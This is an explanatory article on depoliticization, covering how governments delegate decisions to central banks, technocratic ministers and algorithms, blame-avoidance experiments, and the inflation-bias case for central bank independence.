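# Depoliticization through delegation to technocratic and algorithmic bodies

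## What depoliticization means and how decisions are delegated

Depoliticization means moving a decision, or the appearance of responsibility for it, out of reach of open political choice. Elected governments do this mostly by delegating decisions to a central bank, a regulator, a supranational institution or, increasingly, an automated system. This matters for democracy because elections let voters reward or punish the people who decide, and delegation changes who those people are. In one much-studied case, the British government gave up setting interest rates in May 1997.

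Until then the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, made the final decision on interest rates. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco commentary on the reform, the Chancellor met the Governor of the Bank of England every month, and the Bank could not change rates on its own. Gordon Brown, Chancellor in the new Labour government, made the last such decision on 6 May 1997, when he met the Governor and raised the official rate from 6 to 6.25 per cent. Several big lenders raised their own rates in response. Coyle and Cicutti, reporting for the *Independent*, put the cost at about £13 a month on a typical £50,000 mortgage. Because the decision was Brown's, borrowers who resented the increase knew to blame him.

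After the same meeting, Brown announced that the Bank would set rates from then on. The government kept the right to choose the inflation target, and a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee replaced what the Treasury's press release called a "personalised system" (reproduced in UKPOL, *Chancellor announces new framework for Monetary Policy*, 1997). In June, Brown told Parliament that the target was 2.5 per cent and that the Bank would have to send an open letter if inflation missed it by one point in either direction (Hansard, 1997). The committee had already raised rates to 6.5 per cent on 6 June, after its first meeting, and it raised them again to 6.75 per cent on 10 July (Bank of England, *Monetary operations*, 1997). These rises reached the same households by the same route, but no minister had approved them.

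### Four typologies

Writers use "depoliticization" broadly, for the condition of a whole society, or narrowly, for something governments do (Buller, Dönmez and colleagues, 2019, *Comparing Strategies of (De)Politicisation in Europe*). Those who use it broadly, including the philosophers Chantal Mouffe and Jacques Rancière, argue that a consensus around market values has crowded out real debate and that elections merely choose between similar administrators. Buller and colleagues cite Jonathan Dean's complaint that this thesis often rests on little or no evidence, and add that some versions describe a system so total that it is hard to see how anyone could resist it. The narrow use has produced typologies that researchers can apply to particular decisions, and four of them dominate the field.

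In 2001 the political economist Peter Burnham gave the founding definition of depoliticization, "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". He meant a strategy that ministers and senior officials can pursue by handing tasks to arm's-length bodies, binding themselves to explicit public rules, or opening policy to outside validation. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official fiscal forecasts, is an example of outside validation. Burnham argues that ministers who do this appear less responsible for decisions but try to keep their influence behind the scenes, so delegation may, he writes in *Depoliticisation economic crisis and political management*, "paradoxically enhance political control". The 1997 reform fits this account well, since the government kept the target and gave up the monthly decision.

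Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, distinguish three tactics. Their institutional depoliticization is Burnham's arm's-length body, and their rule-based depoliticization is his public rule. They add preference-shaping, in which politicians use ideology or rhetoric to persuade people that a matter lies beyond politics, without needing a new body or law.

In his 2007 book *Why We Hate Politics*, Colin Hay defines politics as any situation in which people have a real choice, are able to act on it, can deliberate about it, and will affect others by what they do. Politics can happen in government, in the wider public sphere or in private life. He calls everything outside these spheres the "realm of necessity", where nobody has a choice. Depoliticization moves an issue away from government and towards necessity. A government that passes a function to an independent body or to the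 market moves it from the governmental to the public sphere. When people come to see obesity as each individual's own problem, the issue moves from the public to the private sphere. When a minister says that globalisation has left no choice, the issue moves into the realm of necessity. Politicization is the reverse process, as when people stop regarding environmental damage as an act of nature, then campaign about it, then legislate.

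In 2014 Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders built on Hay's steps to distinguish three forms of depoliticization, which Wood summarises in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. In the governmental form, ministers delegate decisions. In the societal form, an issue fades because journalists, interest groups and politicians stop discussing it. In the discursive form, people present an issue as fate. The main change from Burnham is that newspapers, celebrities and people talking in everyday life can all depoliticize an issue or resist its depoliticization.

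Three cases show how far the schemes overlap: an independent central bank, a law requiring the government to balance its budget, and the claim, familiar from Margaret Thatcher's slogan, that there is no alternative to a policy.

| Case | Burnham | Flinders and Buller | Hay | Wood and Flinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central bank | Task given to an arm's-length body | Institutional | From government to the public sphere | Governmental |
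| Balanced-budget law | Explicit public rule | Rule-based | No obvious place | Partly governmental, partly discursive |
| "There is no alternative" | No technique of its own | Preference-shaping | Into the realm of necessity | Discursive |

The central bank is easy to place in Hay's scheme, but the budget law is harder because it gives no power to anyone outside government. Ministers still propose the budget and parliament still votes on it. Ministers can now say that the law leaves them no choice, which sounds like Hay's necessity even though the decision has never left the governmental sphere. *Repoliticizing Depoliticization* (Jessop, 2014) offers distinctions that fit this case better. It separates the polity (the institutions and boundaries of the political sphere) from politics (the struggle to influence state power) and policy (what the state decides to do). On this view, a balanced-budget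 rule such as the Eurozone's Fiscal Compact changes the polity in a way that narrows the policies anyone can later pursue.

Wamsley (2025), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, points out that British governments impose fiscal rules on themselves and frequently break or adjust them, yet the rules remain central to fiscal policy. Several scholars he cites conclude that the appeal to discipline matters more politically than the constraint itself.

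The slogan about alternatives shows another gap in Burnham's list of techniques, which has no separate entry for a change in how governments defend a policy. Wamsley recounts Hay's distinction between two periods of market reform. The New Right of the 1980s argued for its programme in moral terms, as the right answer to a crisis. The centre-left governments that followed accepted much of the programme but defended it as unavoidable in a global economy. Only the later defence counts as depoliticization in the discursive sense.

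Wood gives examples of issues that are depoliticized in one form but not in another. Policy on IVF treatment or prostitution can be made at arm's length from ministers while the public argues about it fiercely. Immigration can be in the news every day, but Wood would still call it depoliticized if the only option under discussion is to reduce it. So how depoliticized an issue is depends on the form being considered, and a study that finds an effect of "depoliticization" on citizens has usually examined only one form.

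Scholars who classify depoliticization differently also disagree about its causes. Wamsley traces Burnham's account to a Marxist theory in which the capitalist state must keep economics apart from politics to survive. Hay finds this fatalistic and treats depoliticization as something politicians choose because of ideas that others could contest. Burnham objects that the broader definitions lead to the bland conclusion that depoliticization is everywhere. Toplišek (2019), in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, also criticizes Hay, arguing that his hierarchy of spheres describes how issues move but doesn't explain why so many have moved downwards. The governmental form has one advantage over the others for research on citizens. A law that makes a central bank independent has a date, so a researcher can compare what people thought and did before and after it.

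### Whether delegated decisions stay political

One objection to the term "depoliticization" is that delegation does not remove politics. A rise in interest rates costs borrowers money and pays savers, whoever orders it. Experts with the same target can disagree about what to do. In November 2025 the Monetary Policy Committee voted five to four to hold the rate at 4 per cent, with the minority preferring a cut to 3.75 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025). Politicians were also involved in the committee from the start. Rodgers notes in *Changes at the Bank of England* that two members announced by the Chancellor sat at its first meeting. Flinders and Buller themselves prefer the term "arena-shifting", and Wamsley reports that much of the later literature agrees that politics continues in a place further from elections.

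These points are true, but they prove less than they seem to. Jessop warns against seeing politics wherever there is power, because depoliticization then means only a change in where power operates, and the term explains nothing. The 1997 change did alter who could be held accountable for interest rates. Accountability is usually defined as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. Before the change, a Chancellor who raised rates had to answer to the House of Commons and then to voters. The committee publishes its votes and reasons and must explain any large miss of its target, which provides the explanation and some of the questioning that accountability requires, but voters cannot remove its members. They can still punish the government for choosing the wrong target or for delegating at all, though that is an imprecise way to object to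 a quarter-point change in rates.

Brown liked to cite the Bank's independence as evidence of his democratic credentials. In *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, a review of the 2007 book, Leighton draws on Hay to reply that giving power away to depoliticize it differs from giving it away so that more people can deliberate and act together. A citizens' assembly with real authority would be an example of the second kind of delegation.

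Delegating power does not always transfer accountability for how it is used. *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* (Diamond, 2013) cites scholars who doubt that ministers want to look constrained and think they want to appear in command, especially in a crisis. On Diamond's account, the Blair government delegated responsibility for running public services while tightening control by Downing Street and the Treasury, so a patient with a complaint about a hospital might reasonably have blamed the minister, the managers or both. The wish to avoid blame is one of several motives for delegation, and it competes with the wish to take credit.

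### Principals, agents and the bodies that receive power

Political scientists borrowed their basic model of delegation from economics. A principal holds some power but lacks the time, knowledge or credibility to use it well, and so grants it to an agent. The agent then knows more about its own work than the principal does, and may have its own aims. The principal can reduce these risks in advance by writing a precise mandate, choosing the right people and laying down procedures. It can also act afterwards, through reports, audits, budget cuts or, as a last resort, repeal. These controls all take effort, and a principal who supervised everything would save none by delegating. Some agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does, is therefore normal.

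In a parliamentary democracy, principals and agents form a chain. Voters choose members of parliament, who sustain ministers, who direct officials. An elected minister is thus an agent of the voters and a principal to the bodies below. An independent body adds a link to the chain and deliberately weakens the minister's control. This fits the simple principal-agent model less well, because a principal normally wants an obedient agent. A government that creates an independent central bank wants an agent it cannot easily command, because a promise of low inflation has little credibility if the Chancellor can break it before an election. Some scholars call this kind of agent a trustee. Britain compromises by letting the government choose the goal and the central bank choose the means.

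The bodies that receive power differ mainly in how easily an elected government could take it back.

- Executive agencies run services such as licensing or benefits under goals that ministers set, and ministers can usually reorganise them without much difficulty.
- Independent regulators make rules and decide cases in fields such as energy, medicines or competition. Ministers may appoint their heads but cannot direct them day to day.
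- Central banks have similar protection, often stronger, for monetary policy.
- Fiscal councils, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility, forecast and assess. They decide nothing about tax or spending, but a Chancellor who ignores them pays a price in credibility.
- Supranational institutions, such as the European Commission and the European Central Bank, hold powers under treaties that no single national parliament can rewrite alone.

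Courts and private contractors also make decisions that ministers once made, and software can too. A government can also limit its own choices without creating a new body, by tying its currency to an outside standard. Britain did this under the gold standard and again in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of linked currencies.

Delegation has spread quickly. Wamsley writes that most capitalist states made their central banks independent during the 1990s. The International Monetary Fund's dataset of fiscal rules lists more than a hundred economies with at least one rule by the end of 2021, up from fewer than ten in 1990, and its companion dataset records fiscal councils in about fifty countries. These figures count laws and institutions, so they include a rule even if the government often breaks it. Delegation can also collapse, as it did in four British economic policy experiments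 listed by Buller and colleagues: the return to gold (1925 to 1931), the Medium Term Financial Strategy (1979 to 1985), membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism (1990 to 1992), and Labour's fiscal rules (1997 to 2007).

### Measuring efficacy, turnout and trust

Hay's larger claim was that this delegation helped to put people off politics. He argued that politicians who keep announcing that they cannot or should not decide things give people little reason to care who the politicians are. He put more blame on this supply side of politics than on the citizens. Most explanations of disaffection had been what he called "demand-side" and pointed to citizens who had become less deferential, less rooted in their communities or simply younger. Researchers testing Hay's claim mostly use three measures of what citizens think and do.

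Political efficacy is a person's sense of having influence, and it can be external or internal. External efficacy is the belief that government responds to people like oneself. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, measures it by asking whether respondents agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". Internal efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it. The survey measures this by asking whether politics sometimes seems so complicated that "a person like me can't really understand what's going on". Disagreement indicates high efficacy in both cases. Delegation bears most directly on external efficacy, though debate in terms of bond yields and output gaps could plausibly lower internal efficacy too.

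Turnout is the share of people who vote. Official figures divide the votes cast by either the registered electorate or the whole voting-age population, and the two results can differ widely in a country where many adults never register. Turnout can also be measured by survey. The European Social Survey, for example, includes the question "Did you vote in the last national election?", with the country and date filled in. Surveys usually overstate turnout because some people who didn't vote say they did, but only a survey can connect whether people voted with their opinions.

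Since 1958, respondents to the American survey have reported "how much of the time" they think they can trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". Respondents to the European Social Survey rate their trust in each of several institutions from 0 to 10, including the national parliament, politicians and the legal system. Researchers cannot tell from a single question about "the government" whether someone trusts the central bank and despises the cabinet.

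These measures can easily diverge, so they should not be treated as signs of a single underlying condition, although much writing on "anti-politics" lists falling turnout and falling trust together. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, about nine in ten registered electors turn out whether trust is high or low. Elsewhere, an angry voter who trusts nobody may turn out to remove the government, while a contented one may stay at home because either party would be acceptable. People can also feel able to understand politics but be certain that nobody in power is listening, as many in protest movements do.

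Delegation gives a particular reason to expect trust and efficacy to diverge. Political scientists distinguish output legitimacy, acceptance earned through good results, from input legitimacy, acceptance earned by giving citizens a say. An independent agency that does its job well could raise trust through its results while the same citizens correctly report that they have less say than before. A survey that asked only about trust would record this as an improvement. Turnout might not change, since people also vote from habit or duty. *Depoliticisation, governance and political participation* (Fawcett and Marsh, 2022) cautions that observers often take falling participation as proof of a depoliticized citizenry, even though forms of participation are changing and some people who have given up on parties now take part in politics in other ways.

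## Delegation as a way to avoid blame

A minister who delegates a decision may hope to pass on the blame for it. Suppose she foresees that a hospital ward will have to close and asks an independent panel to choose which one. The patients who lose their local service will decide for themselves whom to blame, and the strategy works only if they blame her less than they would have if she had chosen the ward herself. Anyone who explains delegation this way has to show both that blame moves to the body that makes the decision and that politicians delegate because they expect it to.

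### Why politicians fear blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to negativity bias, meaning that voters feel losses more keenly than gains. On this view, a government that takes £10 a week from a million pensioners and gives it to a million others should lose support overall. Politicians respond by keeping awkward matters off the agenda, finding scapegoats, joining the popular side once it is obvious, or "passing the buck", which delegation lets them do before any blame arises.

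Psychologists have documented the bias well, but it is less clear that it affects how people vote. *Risky business?* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) compares changes in pension and unemployment law with polls of government support in Britain from 1946 and Denmark from 1957, in both cases up to 2014. Except over Danish unemployment benefits, governments lost support after cuts and gained about as much after expansions. When both happened in one year, the gain offset or outweighed the loss. By contrast, *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) cites research on English councils in which voters punished poor performance more than they rewarded good performance. Cuts lose votes on either account, so politicians have blame to avoid. But if Lee and colleagues are right, governments with money to spend can make up for the lost support by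 expanding benefits, and delegation should appeal most to governments that have none.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina applied the idea to American regulators in 1982. A legislature can write detailed rules itself, or it can tell an agency to keep the air clean and leave the details to officials. Legislators who delegate can still claim credit for clean air, while a factory owner who has to buy an expensive filter will complain about the agency. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes Fiorina's conclusion that legislators who hand over a general mandate "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for what follows.

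In his 2011 book *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood divides strategies for avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies use excuses, spin or the timing of an announcement to change how people see a harm. Agency strategies, which include delegation, change who is formally in charge. Policy strategies change what officials do, for example by adopting a fixed procedure so that they can later say they only followed it. A government that lets a contractor's software settle benefit claims combines agency and policy strategies, because it gives the work to an outsider and replaces officials' judgement with a formula.

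Politicians seem to be selective about when they see others as responsible. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance.

### A delegation game

Bartling and Fischbacher studied delegation and blame in a game played by students in Zurich. Four players share 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, can split the points equally or give nine each to himself and a second player, leaving one each for the other two, the receivers. He can also delegate the choice to the second player, who must then pick one of the same two splits. Afterwards the computer selects one of the receivers, who may give up a point to take up to seven from the other players. Bartling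 and Fischbacher use the points taken from each player as a measure of blame.

The table gives the average punishment after an unfair split. In the version with the die, a computer made the choice at random.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
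| The dictator delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to a person escaped about 70 per cent of the punishment. They seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent of dictators delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. There were only 35 or 36 dictators in each version, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Delegating also earned dictators the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for a fair choice and 4.73 for an unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, receivers never learned to punish delegators more, but dictators learned to delegate more often, rising from 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

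The game removes most other reasons to delegate. The second player knew no more than the dictator and gained just as much from an unfair split, so fear of punishment is the only good explanation for the rise in delegation from 17 to 56 per cent.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for how people divide blame. It makes each player responsible in proportion to how far his move raised the probability of the unfair split. Let α be the share of dictators who choose that split themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of second players who choose it when they get the chance. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. Delegation changes it to β, and an unfair choice by the second player takes it to 1. If delegation raised the probability, the dictator's share of the blame is

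(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

and the second player bears the rest. If delegation did not raise it, the second player bears all of it.

In the experiment, α was 0.17, δ was 0.56 and β was 0.40. Receivers who guessed those figures correctly should have given the dictator only 1 or 2 per cent of the blame. But he received about a quarter of the two players' punishment, so receivers seem to have also blamed him for delegating. The formula still predicted punishment better than models based on dislike of inequality or on returning unkindness. It also implies that if everyone knows the second player will choose the unfair split, β is 1 and the dictator bears all the blame. By the same logic, a minister who delegates spending cuts to a body that is certain to make them should avoid none of the blame.

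### Blame for bad roads

Voters judging a council are in a different situation from students punishing strangers over a few francs. James and colleagues asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to maintain the streets. Participants saw three photographs of badly damaged roads, whose quality they rated at under 9 out of 100. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of 250 and told each group something different about who managed the work.

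On a scale from 0 to 100, blame for the politicians was 80.6 among people who read that the politicians managed the service day to day, 76.4 among those who read that a unit inside the council did, and 77.9 among those who read that a private firm did. It was 75.4 among people who learned nothing about the management. Compared with management by politicians, the council unit reduced blame by 4.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The smaller reduction for the private firm could easily have been due to chance.

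James and colleagues conclude that politicians can shed blame by delegating to public managers but not by contracting out. The claim about contracting out is less certain, because the difference in blame between delegating to a council unit and delegating to a firm was not statistically significant. Mentioning the council unit also did no more to reduce blame than not saying who was in charge. The clearest finding is that politicians get more blame when they say they are in charge.

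The reduction is also small, at about 5 per cent of the blame, compared with 70 per cent for the dictators in Zurich. One likely reason is that the second player in Zurich made the whole decision, whereas Normaltown's politicians still paid for the roads and had chosen who would manage them.

### Ministers without a party

*Going technocratic?* (Emanuele, Improta and colleagues, 2022) examines whether parties appoint technocrats as ministers to avoid blame. It measures the share of ministries held by technocrats, defined as ministers with no party affiliation, in 655 cabinets across 20 Western European countries between 1945 and 2021. Governing parties often have to carry out policies that voters dislike but that the EU or financial markets expect. They can keep every ministry and risk punishment at the next election, or give some to outsiders who will take part of the blame. Because this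 means giving up power, parties should do it mainly when voters are ready to desert them.

The figures fit this account. Emanuele and colleagues measured electoral volatility, the net share of the vote that changes hands between parties from one election to the next. Each extra point of volatility was associated with a rise of 0.41 percentage points in the share of technocrats in the cabinet. At a volatility of 20, that share would be about eight points higher than at zero, a large difference given that the average is 7.8 per cent. Economic growth made no detectable difference, although earlier researchers had linked technocrats to recessions.

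The source of the volatility makes the result harder to interpret. Votes moving between government and opposition are the clearest sign of punishment by voters, yet a point of that kind of volatility was associated with only 0.48 points more technocrats, compared with 1.18 when the volatility came from new parties appearing and old ones vanishing. Emanuele and colleagues think governing parties feel most vulnerable when they cannot predict who their rivals will be. But new parties may also appoint outsiders because they have few experienced politicians. The pattern held when the researchers counted only technocrats with expertise relevant to their ministry, but hiring for competence could also explain that. For Italy, where technocrats have become common since the early 1990s, Castaldo and Verzichelli (2025), in *The Rise of Technocratic Ministers in Italy*, consider crises and the strategies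 of those forming the government among the competing explanations.

Emanuele and colleagues did not measure whom voters blamed, and their argument requires only that parties expect blame to shift to technocrats. Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025) call technocrats "the perfect scapegoat" in *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, where they also link technocrats to lower turnout. Technocrats may appeal to parties partly because they later leave. Bartling and Fischbacher found that a consultancy, the McShane Group, advertised interim executives who would take the unpopular decisions and move on, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted". Voters can turn against a technocrat, as they did with Mario Monti, whose non-party government in Italy was popular when it took office in 2011 but lost that popularity soon after its first austerity package. But his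 unpopularity does not show whether voters forgave the parties that kept him in office.

### When blame returns to the politician

Hood calls it "blame reversion" when blame returns to the person who tried to shed it. James and colleagues think this happened in Normaltown because people disliked the politicians' choice of agent. In a survey they cite, 40 per cent of people were concerned about private companies in public services, but only 27 per cent were concerned about charities and voluntary organisations. Walker, James and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this as a general rule in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*. They repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, including samples in Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out did protect politicians, though delegation generally shifted less blame in East Asia.

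Delegation should also fail to shift blame when the politician visibly keeps control. Bartling and Fischbacher tested something close to this by removing the dictator's option to choose the unfair split himself, so he could get it only by delegating. Receivers then deducted 2.85 points from a second player who chose the unfair split, down from 3.96. But the dictator's own punishment rose only from 1.31 to 1.53, and that increase may be due to chance.

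A 2011 experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, gives even more reason to doubt that citizens will see through the tactic. A dictator could leave a recipient with nothing either by keeping $10 or by taking $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing to pass on. The intermediary had no choice, and observers could punish only the dictator. They still punished him less when he went through the intermediary.

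After a real disaster, people have more time to ask who set the terms. Following the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017, Theresa May's government set up a public inquiry and largely excluded social housing funding from its scope. Wood suggests that the inquiry may have depoliticized the funding question. Writing later that year, he also thought that attempts to blame the fire on human error had failed. James and colleagues cite earlier research showing that inquiries have sometimes shifted blame from ministers to agencies. But when a government writes the terms of reference, critics can object to those too.

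### Whether blame passes to an algorithm

Software is an unusual scapegoat because nobody can sack or shame it. The die in the Zurich game is a crude equivalent. It had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split, and when it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator who had relied on it. This was more than twice what dictators lost by delegating to a person, but well below the 4.64 points that dictators in the same version lost for making the unfair choice themselves. A politician who uses an algorithm keeps most of the blame if people think of it as they think of a die, but could shift more of it if they think of the algorithm as an expert.

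Legal scholars have worried most about judges. A judge who frees a defendant against the advice of a risk-scoring program will look reckless if the defendant reoffends, but a judge who followed the program can cite its score as a defense. Researchers tested this concern with nearly 4,200 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. The judge decided alone in some versions and followed or rejected an algorithm's advice in others. The first two of the three samples also included versions in which a probation officer gave the advice.

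Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants in the first two samples put about 9 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, on a judge who had followed the algorithm, and about 6 points more on one who had overruled it. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had no reliably different effect from the software's. The effects were small, and in the third sample they were smaller still and not statistically significant. Many participants thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement ("they hold the office", one wrote). This view seemed to account for about two-thirds of the extra blame on a judge who followed the algorithm, although the researchers warned that this estimate was fragile.

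Other experiments have given the opposite result. When participants read about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, they held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed. Advice from a human reduced responsibility by about as much, and algorithms and human advisers also had similar effects in the first set of experiments.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making AI systems explainable did not change how much people blamed the systems, their developers or their users. People who thought a decision harmful or unfair blamed the designers and users more, but hardly changed their view of the machine. Whether they blamed the machine depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. That could change as people get used to AI in public life, and the drunk-driving samples all predate ChatGPT.

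The larger problem is that the judge in those experiments took advice but still made the decision, which is closer to visible control than to delegation. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software calculated welfare debts with little human checking. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether a minister would escape blame for a scheme like that.

Officials may follow an algorithm in the hope of avoiding blame, even if the public would still blame them. In Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases, and suggested that judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. But judges who simply thought the algorithm was well informed would behave the same way. Some organisations prefer to attribute decisions to people rather than software. UnitedHealth,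 an American health insurer facing a lawsuit over its nH Predict program, maintains that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

### Separating blame from other motives

The Zurich game shows that avoiding blame can be enough to motivate delegation, but governments have other reasons too. Ministers may want expertise they lack, or a credible commitment to low inflation. A single law can serve all these purposes, and ministers will give expertise as their reason for it.

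Governments that delegate to gain expertise should behave differently from those that delegate to avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher open with Machiavelli's advice that princes should delegate unpopular measures and distribute favours themselves. A government seeking expertise has no reason to divide decisions that way, since people who know where to close a hospital presumably also know where to open one. If ministers decide on the openings themselves and delegate the closures, they are probably avoiding blame. Delegation just before a loss that ministers can foresee also looks more suspicious than delegation in a quiet year.

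Private government instructions to a supposedly independent body also count against the commitment explanation and fit the blame explanation well. A government has to give up power in a way that is hard to reverse if it wants to make a promise believable, but it can avoid blame by only appearing to give up power. Researchers could also adapt the Zurich game for serving politicians, asking them to make or delegate a painful decision and randomly varying whether the public will learn who made it. If the politicians delegated much less when the public would not find out, avoiding blame would be the likely reason for delegating, because neither expertise nor the need for a credible promise would have changed.

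The British reform of 1997, which let a Bank of England committee set interest rates, only partly fits the blame-avoidance explanation. It kept Gordon Brown's name off the rate rises that soon followed. But he made one last increase himself when he could have left it to the new committee, and he gave up control of popular rate cuts as well as unpopular rises.

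## Central bank independence, accountability and public trust

Brown's willingness to give up rate cuts too makes more sense if he wanted people to believe a promise of low inflation. A small model, begun by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977 and developed by Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, is the basis for the argument that a government cannot make such a promise convincingly while it sets interest rates itself. The model also helps in working out what voters lose when the decision moves to a central bank.

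### The inflation bias

Suppose that unions and employers agree wages for the coming year. They care about what the wages will buy, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they guessed, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output goes up. If prices rise more slowly, output falls. In symbols,

y − y* = b(π − πᵉ)

where y is output, y* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and b is the strength of the effect. The government dislikes inflation and likes extra output. It tries to make this loss as small as possible:

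½π² − λ(y − y*)

Because inflation is squared, each extra point counts more than the one before. λ (lambda) is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation.

Putting the first equation into the second gives ½π² − λb(π − πᵉ). By the time the government acts, people have already signed their wage contracts, so it can no longer change πᵉ. A little more inflation then adds to the loss at a rate of π, through higher prices, and reduces it at a rate of λb, through higher output. The government keeps inflating until the two are equal:

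π = λb

If λ = 8 and b = 0.5, the government chooses 4 per cent inflation, whatever people expected. Unions and employers anticipate this and build 4 per cent into wages, so output stays at its normal level. Economists call this inflation without any gain in output the inflation bias.

A promise of zero inflation doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the government's loss in four cases, with lower numbers being better.

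| | People expected 0% | People expected 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

If people believe a promise of low inflation, the government does better by breaking it, because the surprise raises output by 2 per cent. If they don't believe it, keeping it pushes output 2 per cent below normal. Since 4 per cent inflation is the better choice either way, people expect it, and the government ends up with a loss of 8. The loss would have been zero if people had believed the promise and the government had kept it. This is called the time-inconsistency problem, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

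In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a "conservative" central banker, who cares more about low inflation than the government does. A banker with a λ of 2 chooses 2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent inflation. People expect 1 per cent, output is again normal, and the government's loss, by its own standards, falls from 8 to 0.5. The banker must be independent, or the government would overrule the decision as soon as wages were set. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) lists other possible remedies, namely strict limits on money growth, exchange-rate targets, contracts between government and central bank, and the pressure of reputation.

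The model assumes that politicians want looser policy than is good for the country in the long run, and there is some evidence that they do. *Trust in Central Banks* (Ehrmann, 2024) cites a study by Carola Binder of political pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that politicians wanted looser policy in the vast majority of cases. In a speech, Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, presents the inflation of the 1970s as exposing the time-inconsistency problem (ECB, 2026). But the bank's president, Lagarde (2026), in *When it matters most*, attributes that inflation to oil shocks that central banks were unprepared for, not to a lack of independence. Both could be partly right if oil started the inflation and political temptation kept it going.

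### What voters give up

When a government delegates monetary policy to a conservative banker, voters can no longer choose λ, the weight policy places on output relative to inflation. In the model this does them no harm, since output is normal under either the voters' λ or the banker's, and inflation is lower under the banker's. By that logic the ideal λ would be zero. But the result depends on everyone knowing the banker's λ from the start and on there being no unexpected shocks to the economy.

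Suppose instead that the new banker takes over while unions and employers still expect 4 per cent inflation. The banker holds inflation to 1 per cent, and output falls to 1.5 per cent below normal. The people who lose their jobs bear most of that loss. Borrowers with fixed-rate loans lose too. Someone who owes £100,000 at the end of the year owes about £2,900 more in real terms than the borrower and lender expected, and the lender gains the same amount.

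Shocks make λ matter even when everyone understands the central bank. If oil prices jump, inflation rises while output weakens, and someone has to decide how much unemployment to accept to bring inflation down quickly. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker should still care about output, because one who cared only about inflation would respond too harshly. The war in Iran has made this choice topical again. It drove up oil prices and inflation worldwide, and politicians began interfering as central banks took unpopular measures to curb inflation, according to *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain* (2026), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer.

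Changes in interest rates also move money between savers and borrowers, and Ehrmann gives the resulting unpopularity as an important reason for independence. A voter could reply that it is just as good a reason for elections, since democracies normally use them to decide who gains and who loses. British ministers still choose the inflation target, but the target doesn't determine λ. One committee might return inflation to target within a year and another might take three, with very different effects on employment.

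Voters in the euro area have even less control. The treaty makes price stability the ECB's primary objective, and the bank decides what that means. It aimed for inflation below but close to 2 per cent until July 2021, and has aimed for 2 per cent since. The bank explains its decisions and answers questions at parliamentary hearings. But Rehm and Ulrich (2025), in *The End Justifies the Means?*, point out that no political body can sanction it without a cumbersome treaty change, although people can challenge it in court.

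Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, object to the common practice of equating accountability with transparency. They think accountability should include the power to sanction a central bank that fails to meet its objectives. This power would give the bank a stronger reason to keep its promise, but it would not give voters a say over λ, so the bank could hit its target every year with a λ that most voters would reject.

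### Legal and actual independence

Researchers usually measure independence by scoring central bank laws on criteria such as who appoints the governor and for how long, who has the final word on policy, and whether the bank may lend to the government. The two classic indices, both from the early 1990s, use 15 and 16 criteria but share only nine. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 with an index that combines the two and adds further criteria.

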